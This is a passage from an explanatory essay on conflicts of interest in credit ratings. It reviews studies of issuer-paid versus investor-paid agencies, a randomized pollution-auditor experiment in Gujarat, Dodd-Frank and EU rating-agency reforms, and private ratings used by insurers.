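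The studies therefore support the claim that commercial pressure raised some ratings. The strongest evidence is that each agency's adjustments followed its competitor's model. The studies do not support putting a percentage on this effect, partly because fees, loan risk and the complexity of securities all increased together between 2005 and 2007. A single national fall in house prices then affected all the securities, so the thousands of downgrades that followed are not independent evidence. The economists also did not know what the agency had earned from each deal or what it would have lost by refusing.

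More data of the same kind would not solve the problem, because issuers paid for nearly every rating in these samples. Estimating the effect of payment requires ratings of similar securities from agencies that were paid in different ways.

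## What happens when someone else pays or chooses

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. For about four years, the two largest agencies rated the same bonds, with issuers paying Moody's and investors paying S&P. The mortgage data don't allow a comparison like this.

### The switch of 1974

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's when only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A change in the economy or in a company's finances should have affected both agencies' ratings, so it can't easily explain why S&P's rose relative to Moody's.

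The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it lowered the yield on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change of method would not have produced that pattern. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found something similar in recent loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's rating. Agencies were 26% less likely to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would have cost the borrower one standard deviation more.

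An effect of this size, a fifth of a letter category, would explain little of the mortgage failure. A security that goes from AAA to junk falls at least four categories, which is at least twenty times as much. But the pressure on mortgage ratings was probably stronger than anything S&P faced in 1974, because the fees were contingent and the banks were few and powerful.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switch and reaches a more favourable conclusion. An issuer that hires an agency has reason to share unpublished information with it. On this view, S&P's earlier ratings were too low because it lacked that information. The study found that companies that issuer-paid agencies rated more optimistically went on to earn higher profits. It also found that after an agency adopted issuer-pay, its default predictions became more accurate and timely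 relative to those of investor-paid agencies.

Better information would not by itself raise the average rating, since some of it would be bad news. The average would rise if S&P had previously given companies lower ratings because they were hard to assess, or if issuers mostly passed on good news, and both are plausible. The increases on high-fee bonds fit the conflict of interest better than they fit better information. The increases on weaker companies fit both explanations, because private information may matter most for companies whose prospects are uncertain. The 1974 comparison is therefore good evidence that the switch in payment raised ratings, but much weaker evidence that it made them less accurate.

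### A third agency that issuers could hire

Before and after the crisis, politicians often proposed more competition as a cure for bad ratings. Fitch's growth from the late 1990s provided a test. It gave issuers another agency to choose from, and they paid Fitch just as they paid Moody's and S&P.

In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the first and second halves of 1995–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences between industries to see how the older agencies' ratings changed where Fitch became a serious rival.

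The older agencies' ratings rose and became less informative. A 14-point increase in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) went with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine after the researchers controlled for each company's finances. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which have more reason to care about their ratings. The link between ratings and bond yields was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch was strong than in those where it was weak. The change in default prediction was more striking:

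| Fitch's share of the industry's ratings | How much likelier a junk-rated company was to default within three years than an investment-grade one |
|---|---|
| Low (25th percentile) | 7.7 times |
| High (75th percentile) | 2.2 times |

Becker and Milbourn think competition probably produced these results by reducing Moody's and S&P's expected future profits, which gave the two agencies less reason to protect their reputations. Bolton and colleagues' model contains the same mechanism. Rating shopping does not easily explain the results, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold to the public in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. A company therefore cannot suppress their ratings by hiring Fitch.

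The main doubt is whether Fitch caused the change or merely grew in industries where ratings were already getting worse. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster in industries where borrowing or profits were rising. The bonds Fitch rated tended to have lower ratings from the other two agencies, which would have hidden the effect rather than created it. Accounting figures predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong, so those industries do not seem to have been harder to assess. These checks address the most obvious alternatives, but Fitch did not enter industries at random, and some unmeasured trend could still have affected both its growth and the ratings.

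The effect may also depend on which agency enters. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, finds that Moody's and S&P's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. Neither study covers mortgage securities. No similar before-and-after comparison is available for structured finance because Fitch was already well established there.

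### Agencies that investors pay

A few agencies still sell their ratings to investors. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's with one of them, Rapid Ratings. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to reflect default risk. Moody's deliberately avoids frequent changes, but its ratings still lagged after the researchers accounted for that. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking companies from safest to riskiest. The two firms may also differ in their methods and staff, so who pays may explain only part of the gap.

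Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...*, partly avoided this problem by comparing S&P's ratings of the same companies before and after Egan-Jones, a small investor-paid agency, began to cover them. The study followed 588 companies that Egan-Jones began to cover between 1999 and 2011. Before that coverage began, S&P's ratings were only weakly related to a standard estimate of each company's default risk. Afterwards, they responded about three times as strongly to changes in credit risk, according to a digest of the paper by the CFA Institute (2014), an association of investment professionals. Investors also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades.

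Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover. It may have picked those whose credit was about to attract more attention, and S&P's ratings of them might have improved anyway. But S&P seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. If S&P had been copying a useful source, it should also have responded to higher ratings. The pattern suggests that S&P worried about being publicly contradicted by an agency that the issuer had not hired.

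Egan-Jones and Fitch put different kinds of pressure on S&P. S&P risked losing an issuer's business to Fitch if it rated that issuer strictly. Egan-Jones was not competing for the issuer's fee, but its lower ratings could make S&P's look too generous. Company managers also seem to have responded to Egan-Jones's coverage. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that they voluntarily disclosed more bad news after Egan-Jones began covering their companies, particularly where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings.

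An investor-paid agency can therefore be a useful check on the others even if its own ratings are no better, and a more recent comparison suggests that they are not better. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares Egan-Jones's corporate bond ratings with those of three issuer-paid agencies. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. An investor could not have worked out which of these ratings to trust just from knowing who paid for them.

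### What companies tell the agencies they pay

S&P's advantage over Egan-Jones may come from information it gets from the companies it rates. American rules limit what managers can tell some investors and analysts without telling the rest, but rating agencies are exempt. Companies that hire an agency usually have it sign a confidentiality agreement, then show it budgets, forecasts and loan contracts. The agency's analysts also visit the company and question its senior managers.

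Huang and Wang, accounting professors at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and a colleague studied whether this access helps to reveal fraud. They examined 177 cases of accounting fraud between 1999 and 2018 at companies that both S&P and Egan-Jones rated. S&P had the more obvious conflict of interest, because the companies were its clients, but its first downgrade or other negative action came 83 to 121 days before Egan-Jones's on average.

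Negative rating actions from either agency improved fraud detection only slightly. Huang and Wang's initial model, which used market prices, accounting ratios and analysts' recommendations, classified companies correctly only 54% of the time. Adding S&P's negative actions improved that by 2.5%, and adding Egan-Jones's by about 1%. Egan-Jones is also a much smaller firm, so the comparison doesn't show how much of S&P's advantage came from confidential documents and how much from its greater resources.

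Better access is a reason to let agencies see confidential information, but a company can share it with an agency that it neither chose nor pays. Huang and Wang suggest that regulators could require companies to give certain unpublished information to every agency under controlled conditions. If that worked, investor-paid agencies could have the same information as issuer-paid ones without depending on issuers for income.

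### What investors want from a rating

Investors do not always want accurate ratings either. An investor who owns a bond gains if its rating rises, and one who has bet against it gains if the rating falls. An agency can ignore these wishes more easily if it does not know its clients' positions. In January 2013, the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones, partly for falsely stating that it did not know its clients' positions. Its staff knew some clients' holdings, and on at least three occasions someone passed information about a client's position to Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes the case and an experiment on the same question.

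Three accounting and finance researchers asked graduate business students to act as rating analysts. Each student received the output of a credit model for two companies, one fairly safe and one risky. Some learned that an important client of their agency stood to gain if the companies did well, and others learned that the client had bet against them. The first group gave higher ratings than the second. The bias was smaller when the students learned that the companies' other investors were sophisticated and so might notice an inaccurate rating. The experiment shows that knowing a client's position can bias a judgement, but it doesn't measure the bias at a real agency, where analysts have careers at stake and managers reviewing their work.

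Regulation gives investors another reason to want high ratings. American insurance companies must hold more capital against riskier bonds, and their regulators use agencies' ratings, including Egan-Jones's, to decide how much. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, gives the charges for each $100 of corporate bonds:

| Rating | Capital required per $100 |
|---|---|
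| A− or higher | $0.40 |
| BBB range | $1.30 |
| BB range | $4.60 |
| B range | $10.00 |

The regulators use the lower rating when a bond has two, and the second lowest when it has three or more. Suppose Moody's rates a bond BB+ and S&P rates it BBB−. An insurer with $100 million of the bond must hold $4.6 million of capital against it. If Egan-Jones then rates the bond BBB−, the second-lowest rating becomes BBB−, and the requirement falls by $3.3 million to $1.3 million, even though the bond is as risky as before.

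Insurers like this rule best when the bond also pays a high yield. Using ratings from 2013 to 2015, Fazeli found that Egan-Jones gave better ratings to higher-yielding bonds than to otherwise similar ones. The effect was stronger near the line between investment grade and junk, where the capital charge more than triples. Moody's ratings did not show this pattern. Some of the Egan-Jones ratings may have been right, because a high yield can compensate investors for things other than default risk, such as the difficulty of selling a bond. Still, Opp and colleagues' theory predicts the concentration near the line. Fazeli concludes that rules tied to ratings can inflate them regardless of who pays the agency.

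### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Nobody assigned payment arrangements at random in any of these comparisons of real agencies. The agencies chose how to charge, and usually whom to rate. The best experimental evidence comes from industrial pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed how auditors there were chosen, paid and checked.

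Since 1996, certain heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Under the usual arrangement, the plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and send their readings to the plant and the regulator.

The system already had safeguards. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, a team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing false reports could lose its licence. The regulator could also fine a plant or have its electricity cut off, and it used these powers often enough that plants cared what the reports said. About one plant in ten in the study had lost its water or power at least once in the year before the experiment.

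Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (some $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently saving money by not taking all the measurements.

### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, and ran through the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned 233 plants at random to a new system and left 240 under the old one as a control group. The new system had four parts:

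- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned to the plants unannounced and repeated 20% of the auditors' readings. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

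A 20% chance of a back-check on each visit is a stronger deterrent than it may seem, because auditors make many visits. If each visit were selected independently, an auditor who invented readings on ten visits would face an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that a checker would repeat the readings from at least one of them.

Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants. The auditors of those plants did not know about the checks in advance, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could therefore compare auditors' reports under each system with the colleges' measurements at the same plants soon afterwards.

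### How often the auditors lied

Under the old system, auditors mostly reported the results the plants needed. The legal limit for suspended particles, a dangerous air pollutant, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that only 7% of control plants exceeded it, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of the plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. A reading just inside the limit kept the plant out of trouble, looked less suspicious than a very low one, and cost little to invent.

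A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so a mismatch between two readings does not prove that the auditor lied. Variation of that kind would push some readings up and others down, however, and would not collect them just below the limit. Duflo and colleagues measured false reporting by how much more often auditors found a reading within the limit than the back-checkers did. The difference was much smaller under the new system:

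| Pollutants | Readings falsely reported as within the limit, old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Water | 27.3% | 10.7% |
| Air | 31.1% | −3.4% |

The negative figure means that auditors under the new system reported slightly fewer air readings within the limit than the back-checkers found. False reports of compliance fell by about 80% across all pollutants, but auditors under the new system still reported too many particle readings just below the limit.

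Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second, which helps test whether the new system simply attracted more honest firms. These firms reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system than at their other plants, compared with a 15-point difference across all firms. The difference within firms was less statistically certain in a stricter comparison that also used the back-checks. The results suggest that most of these auditors could measure pollution properly and did so when the arrangement gave them reason to.

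### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The reduction came mainly from water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been due to chance.

The plants with the highest readings made nearly all the reductions. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The penalties help explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants up to one and a half times over the limit, but in more than 70% of those against plants more than ten times over. Accurate reports therefore made little difference to plants slightly over the limit, but put the dirtiest plants in real danger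 of closure.

The estimated overall reduction in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty control plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They believe the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had high readings for other pollutants and a history of violations. The evidence that auditors became more truthful is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how much pollution fell.

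### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot establish this, because every plant in the new system received the whole package. It isn't even a pure test of who pays. Plants under the new system differed from the control group in who chose the auditor, who paid, how much the auditor received and whether anyone checked the work. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they argue that some of the parts would have failed alone:

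| Part | What it prevents | Why it might fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A plant cannot replace a strict auditor | If plants still bargained over the fee, it might not cover the measurements |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Pay no longer depends on a good result | A plant could pay the auditor secretly if nobody checked the readings |
| Back-checks | An auditor who invents readings risks discovery | If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win clients |
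| Accuracy bonus | Careful work earns more than careless work | It needs back-checks to measure accuracy |

The experiment gives some hints about which parts of the new system mattered. Auditors under it were already reporting higher pollution in the first year, before the bonus began, so the other parts must have had some effect. Their reported readings then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The bonus probably improved accuracy further, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, and something else could have changed that season. Tentative evidence suggests that the back-checks also helped. Control-group auditors reported more accurately after a back-check at one of their plants, presumably because they now expected others.

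Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The new fee was 21,000 rupees more than control plants paid on average, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking and analysing the samples properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the work. An average auditor who did the job honestly therefore made no extra profit from the higher fee, while one who skipped the work could have kept the increase.

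The new system also did not clearly change how many plants failed to submit an audit, which was about 30% in each group in the first year. Some of these plants disputed that the rule applied to them. Duflo and colleagues suspect that some especially dirty plants avoided filing. They also caution that the experiment lasted only two years, and that the back-checkers might have begun colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

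## The Dodd-Frank and EU reforms and their measured effects

The United States and the European Union both rewrote their laws on rating agencies after the crisis, but still let issuers choose and pay the agencies. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, and the SEC adopted its main rules for agencies under it in August 2014. The EU passed three regulations, in 2009, 2011 and 2013. Legislators hoped to improve agencies' behavior, make them easier to contradict and sue, and reduce buyers' dependence on them. The US Senate also voted to stop issuers of structured products from choosing the agency, but that measure never took effect.

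### Supervision and fines

For thirty years the SEC decided which agencies counted as "nationally recognized" without defining the term, an approach the Congressional Research Service (2024) sums up as "we know it when we see it". A 2006 law introduced registration and oversight. In 2007 the SEC used its new powers to forbid an agency from rating any client that had supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous year. This limit mainly constrains small agencies. It would have done little about the mortgage ratings, since no issuer supplied close to 10% of S&P's revenue.

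Dodd-Frank created an Office of Credit Ratings in the SEC, which examines every recognised agency each year and publishes a summary. Under the 2014 rules, people who sell ratings may not take part in deciding them. The SEC also requires an agency to record its reasons when its rating of an asset-backed security differs materially from the result of a model that played a substantial part in the rating. Griffin and Tang had no such records, so they had to infer the reasons for the adjustments in their sample.

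Some of the old practices have continued. The SEC (2025) summarised its 2024 examinations without naming the agencies at fault. At one small agency, a senior employee with a sales role told an analyst that numerous ratings needed action, and the agency hurriedly called a committee meeting to act on them. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence ratings but sent the employee a warning letter. Another agency had no record of why its rating of an asset-backed security departed from its model, and argued that the model had not mattered much. A year earlier, examiners found that a small agency assessed its analysts in a way that rewarded speed regardless of quality.

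In Europe, the 2011 regulation gave supervision to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which can fine an agency or withdraw its registration. ESMA (2026) most recently fined Moody's German company for failing to send it complete and accurate data. The larger penalties on both sides of the Atlantic include these:

| Date | Regulator and agency | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
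| January 2015 | SEC, S&P | $58 million | Misleading statements about its methods for commercial mortgage securities, among other things |
| August 2018 | SEC, Moody's | $16.25 million | Weak controls over rating models, and unclear rating symbols |
| March 2019 | ESMA, Fitch | €5.1 million | Rating companies on whose boards a large Fitch shareholder sat |
| March 2021 | ESMA, Moody's | €3.7 million | Conflicts of interest involving its shareholders |
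| November 2022 | SEC, S&P | $20 million | Sales staff taking part in the rating of a mortgage security |
| September 2024 | SEC, six agencies | $49 million in total | Failure to keep employees' messages |
| July 2026 | ESMA, Moody's Germany | €2.1 million | Misreporting to ESMA |

These fines are small for the firms concerned. S&P took in $3.3 billion from ratings in 2023, so its fine for letting sales staff take part in a rating decision came to about two days' revenue. Neither regulator imposed any of these fines because a rating proved wrong. American law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, and EU law puts a similar limit on ESMA. The regulators can punish an agency for failing to record why it adjusted a rating, but they can do little if the recorded reason is bad.

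### Data for agencies that nobody hired

Egan-Jones's coverage seems to have made S&P more responsive to risk, and the SEC tried to create similar pressure for structured products. Since June 2010, an amendment to its Rule 17g-5 has required arrangers to put everything they give to the agency they hire on a password-protected website that other recognised agencies can read. An agency that opens the files of ten or more securities in a year must rate at least 10% of them, so it can't use the site only to study its competitors' business.

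Few unsolicited ratings followed. Access to data removes one obstacle to contradicting a competitor, but an agency that nobody has hired must still pay analysts to model thousands of loans. It also has trouble charging for the result, a problem that helped end the investor-pays model in the 1970s. If it antagonises an arranger, it might lose its next paid assignment.

### A board to choose the agency

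In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, that went further than anything in the final law. It would have created a Credit Rating Agency Board under the SEC, with a majority of members representing investors. An issuer that wanted a rating for a structured product would have applied to the board, which would have picked the agency for the first rating by lottery, rotation or another method it chose. The issuer would still have paid a fee. The board would also have reviewed the agencies' accuracy each year and could have sent more work to those that did well.

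The proposal resembles the platform that Mathis and colleagues recommended, and part of the system tested in Gujarat. It would have removed much of the gain from rating shopping. In the earlier example of a complex tranche, shopping among five honest agencies cut the loss cushion from 20% to 14.2%, while an agency picked at random would require 20% on average. The amendment allowed issuers to buy more ratings after the first, so an issuer could still have obtained a lenient rating, but it would have appeared next to one from an agency the issuer had not selected.

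Opponents objected that investors might treat a rating from a government-appointed agency as officially approved, and that agencies guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well. Bolton and colleagues' model supports the second objection. The board was meant to address this by rewarding accuracy, but accuracy is hard to measure in time. In Gujarat a second team could repeat a pollution reading within ten days, whereas it may take years and a recession to show that a AAA rating was wrong. A board that judged agencies on their record in 2006 would have seen very few failures.

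House and Senate negotiators replaced the board with section 939F of the act, which required the SEC to study the matter and then set up the Senate's system unless it found an alternative that would serve investors better. The section set a deadline for the study but none for the rules. The SEC asked for comments in May 2011 and sent its *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* in December 2012. The staff reviewed the Senate's plan, the data-sharing rule and several ways of making investors pay, and recommended a round-table discussion. The SEC held one in May 2013, but its rules of August 2014 contained no assignment system. Nobody has therefore tried assignment on credit ratings, so its record elsewhere is the best available evidence on whether it would work.

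### Taking ratings out of the law

Section 939A of Dodd-Frank targeted the regulatory license by ordering every federal agency to identify where its rules relied on credit ratings and to substitute another standard. In 2012, bank regulators replaced the test that dated from 1936, and a bank must now judge for itself whether a bond's issuer can meet its commitments. The SEC rewrote its capital rule for broker-dealers in 2013 and its rule for money market funds in 2015.

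Mortgage tranches were harder, because a regulator still needs some way to tell a safe one from a risky one. The regulators' formula for banks, adopted in 2013, uses facts about the pool. It starts with *K*, the capital a bank would hold against the loans if it owned them directly (usually 8%), and *W*, the share of the loans that are seriously overdue or in foreclosure. These give an adjusted figure

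*K*ₐ = (1 − *W*)*K* + 0.5*W*.

A tranche that takes losses below *K*ₐ requires a dollar of capital for every dollar invested. Above *K*ₐ, the requirement at a distance *x* is e^(−*x*/(*pK*ₐ)), averaged over the width of the tranche. The value of *p* is 0.5 for ordinary pools and 1.5 for pools made of other tranches, so the requirement falls more slowly for pools of tranches. The table shows the requirement for a tranche that takes the losses between 15% and 20% of a pool, with *K* at 8%.

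| The pool | Capital per $100 of the tranche |
|---|---|
| Loans, none seriously overdue | $10 |
| Loans, 10% seriously overdue | $43 |
| Tranches of other securities, none seriously overdue | $46 |

The formula responds to missed payments even if no agency has downgraded anything, and it treats the CDO structure as high-risk from the start. But it still depends on past payments, so a subprime pool with no late borrowers in its first months would have appeared as safe under the formula as it did in Moody's ratings.

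A substitute for ratings can also be more lenient than the ratings. In 2009, state insurance regulators stopped using ratings for mortgage securities and had a financial firm estimate the losses, first Pimco and later BlackRock. The regulators chose the firm, and no issuer was involved. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry*, found that the change removed the capital insurers had held against unexpected losses on these securities. Insurers then became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets, and bought more of the risky new mortgage securities. The loss estimates may have been honest, because the lower capital requirements came from the rule that converted the estimates into requirements.

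Europe moved more slowly. A 2013 EU regulation set a 2020 target for removing ratings from EU law if good alternatives existed, but the capital rules for European banks and insurers still use them.

### Liability

American courts had often treated ratings as opinions protected by the First Amendment. Dodd-Frank made it easier to start a lawsuit against an agency, because an investor now has to allege only that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. It also repealed Rule 436(g), which had exempted the recognised agencies from the liability that experts such as accountants face under the Securities Act of 1933. Those experts are liable for errors in the parts of a prospectus that they agree to take responsibility for, unless they can prove they took proper care.

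The repeal took effect when the president signed the act, and the agencies responded by refusing permission to print their ratings in prospectuses. This hardly mattered for company bonds, since issuers could leave the rating out. But SEC rules required prospectuses for publicly sold asset-backed securities to disclose any rating on which the sale depended. Without the agencies' permission, issuers could not produce a lawful prospectus, and the public market for these securities stopped. Ford's lending arm asked the SEC for help, and on 22 July 2010 SEC staff wrote that they would not recommend enforcement action against issuers that omitted the ratings. The letter was to last six months, but in November the staff extended it indefinitely.

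The agencies won this dispute because buyers could not do without them. An auditor that refused to sign would lose its clients to one that agreed, but all the important agencies refused together, so the SEC had to either give way or let the market stay shut. The episode shows the risk of adding liability while keeping the rules and mandates that make the assessor indispensable.

The EU's 2013 regulation lets investors and issuers sue an agency that breaks the rules intentionally or through gross negligence. The investor must show that the breach affected the rating and that it was reasonable to rely on the rating. National courts define the remaining terms, so the strength of the right varies between countries. The right would not cover an honest mistake like S&P's estimate of the correlation between mortgage securities.

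### European limits on the issuer's choice

The EU also tried to loosen the tie between issuers and their agencies directly. The 2013 regulation has four main provisions on this:

- An issuer that wants a rating for a structured product must hire at least two agencies that are independent of each other.
- An issuer that plans to use two or more agencies should consider one with under 10% of the market, and must record its decision if it doesn't appoint one, as Regulation Tomorrow, a law firm's blog, explains.
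- An agency may rate new re-securitisations (securities built from other tranches, such as mortgage CDOs) containing assets from the same originator for only four years, after which it must stop for up to four more.
- A shareholder with 5% or more of one agency may not own 5% or more of another.

The requirement for two ratings would have changed little before 2008, because most American mortgage securities already had two and the agencies tended to match each other's results. A law that makes the issuer hire both agencies doesn't prevent them from matching.

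Rotation gives an agency less to gain from pleasing a client, because it will lose the client anyway. But the EU required rotation only for re-securitisations, which banks had almost stopped making, and it has banned most new re-securitisations since 2019, so there is little European evidence on whether rotation works. In Gujarat, a three-year limit on auditors did not prevent widespread false reports while plants still picked the next auditor.

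### Whether ratings improved

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings before and after July 2010. After allowing for companies' finances and the state of the economy, they found that agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and that their downgrades moved share and bond prices less. They found no sign that ratings had become more accurate. They argue that agencies facing greater legal and political risk protected themselves by being pessimistic, since they were unlikely to be sued for rating a bond too low. The changes were larger in industries where Fitch had a small market share. According to Becker and Milbourn, Moody's and S&P have the most valuable reputations to protect in those industries.

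The finding that false warnings increased mostly repeats the finding that ratings fell, because the study counts a junk rating as a false warning if the company does not default within a year. By that standard, nearly every junk rating is a false warning. Fitch's ten-year default rate of 13.53% for BB bonds implies a yearly rate of about 1.4%, so more than 98 of every 100 BB ratings would count as false warnings.

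The smaller price reactions are better evidence that downgrades carried less information, but section 939A could also explain them. A downgrade that no longer forces holders to sell or set aside capital should move prices less, even if it is just as well founded. Regulators made most of the changes the section required from 2012 onwards, so they can account for only part of the early effect. The act also applied to every agency from the same day, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

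DeHaan (2017), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, found that corporate ratings performed better after the crisis than before it, while investors relied on them less. The study cannot separate the effect of the law from the effect of the scandal, because fear, embarrassment and new compliance departments would all make agencies more careful.

The evidence on structured products is thinner than the evidence on corporate ratings, which were not the main problem in 2008. One episode in commercial mortgage securities suggests that issuers kept their power over rating agencies. In July 2011, S&P withdrew its ratings from a large deal at the last moment after finding inconsistencies in how it had applied its method. The sale collapsed, and banks stopped hiring S&P for such deals. Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and credit ratings*, found that S&P then rated commercial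 mortgage securities more generously than its competitors did and won back business. It did not become similarly generous in other markets, where it had not lost clients. This happened after Dodd-Frank but before the SEC's 2014 rules.

### Market shares and who pays

Ten years of encouragement for smaller agencies changed the overall market only slightly. The three large agencies issued 98.8% of outstanding American ratings in 2007 and 96.5% at the end of 2012, according to Carrier Management (2013), a trade publication for insurers. Their share was 94.15% at the end of 2023. Their share of revenue fell from 94.1% in 2020 to 91.9% in 2023. In Europe, S&P had 48.6% of the market, Moody's 31.5% and Fitch 10.2%, according to ESMA figures in Reuters' *Big three credit rating agencies maintain dominance in Europe*.

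These totals hide a large change in mortgage securities. Government bonds account for more than three-quarters of outstanding American ratings, and smaller agencies rate few of them. For structured products, the SEC's staff instead measured the share of new securities, by value, that each agency rated. The columns for the first half of 2024 add up to more than 100% because most deals have several ratings.

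| Agency | Mortgage-backed securities | Commercial mortgage securities | Other asset-backed securities | Securities backed by corporate loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch | 62.6% | 62.5% | 49.1% | 41.0% |
| DBRS | 46.0% | 22.4% | 12.9% | 0% |
| KBRA | 42.5% | 48.1% | 20.1% | 0.7% |
| S&P | 14.8% | 23.4% | 54.5% | 54.4% |
| Moody's | 12.9% | 52.1% | 52.4% | 47.5% |

Moody's and S&P once expected to rate nearly every mortgage security. In 2023 Moody's rated 7.3% of them by value and S&P 11.3%. DBRS and KBRA, formerly Kroll Bond Rating Agency, took much of the business. Arrangers can now shop among five agencies, though people who blamed the duopoly might still count the added competition as a success. Fitch's earlier growth in corporate ratings is not an encouraging precedent for such competition.

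The newcomers did not bring back investor-pays. KBRA and Morningstar's American rating business, which later merged with DBRS, both grew out of agencies funded by subscriptions. When they moved into commercial mortgage securities, a few arrangers supplied so much of their revenue that the two agencies would have broken the 10% rule. The SEC gave them temporary exemptions from this conflict-of-interest rule, starting in 2011 and 2012, so that they could adopt issuer-pays and compete with the large agencies.

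Britain's Financial Conduct Authority publishes each agency's payment model alongside its market share. In its *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*, the three large agencies, all paid by issuers, hold about 92% of the market, while the Economist Intelligence Unit, paid by investors, holds 1.9%.

### Private ratings on insurers' investments

The main current dispute over rating inflation concerns private letter ratings, which go only to the party that orders them. Insurers use them for private credit, meaning loans and bonds arranged directly between lenders and borrowers rather than sold on public markets. According to Institutional Investor, American life insurers held $46 billion of privately rated investments in 2018 and $481 billion, or 12% of their bond portfolios, by the end of 2025. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market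 Grows* (2025) reports that 42% of the securities insurers filed with their regulators' national body in 2024 had private ratings, up from 25% a year earlier, and that small and mid-sized agencies had issued more than 80% of the private ratings insurers used.

Section 939A of Dodd-Frank does not cover insurance regulation, because it applies to federal agencies and the states regulate insurance. The states coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which still uses ratings to set the capital that insurers must hold against most bonds. Until 2021 its system had six broad categories, and a bond rated A− needed no more capital than one rated AAA. The NAIC then switched to 20 categories. This matched capital more closely to risk, but a rating one notch higher could now save an insurer money almost anywhere on the scale.

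In *Market Knows Best* (2026), Drexler and Polacek of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago used this reform to test why insurers wanted private ratings. They reasoned that if insurers wanted them to protect borrowers' secrets, the new charges should not have affected who bought them. They found that insurers facing the largest increases in required capital turned to private ratings more than others did. Among large insurers, the difference appeared as early as 2018, after the NAIC had announced its plans but before they took effect.

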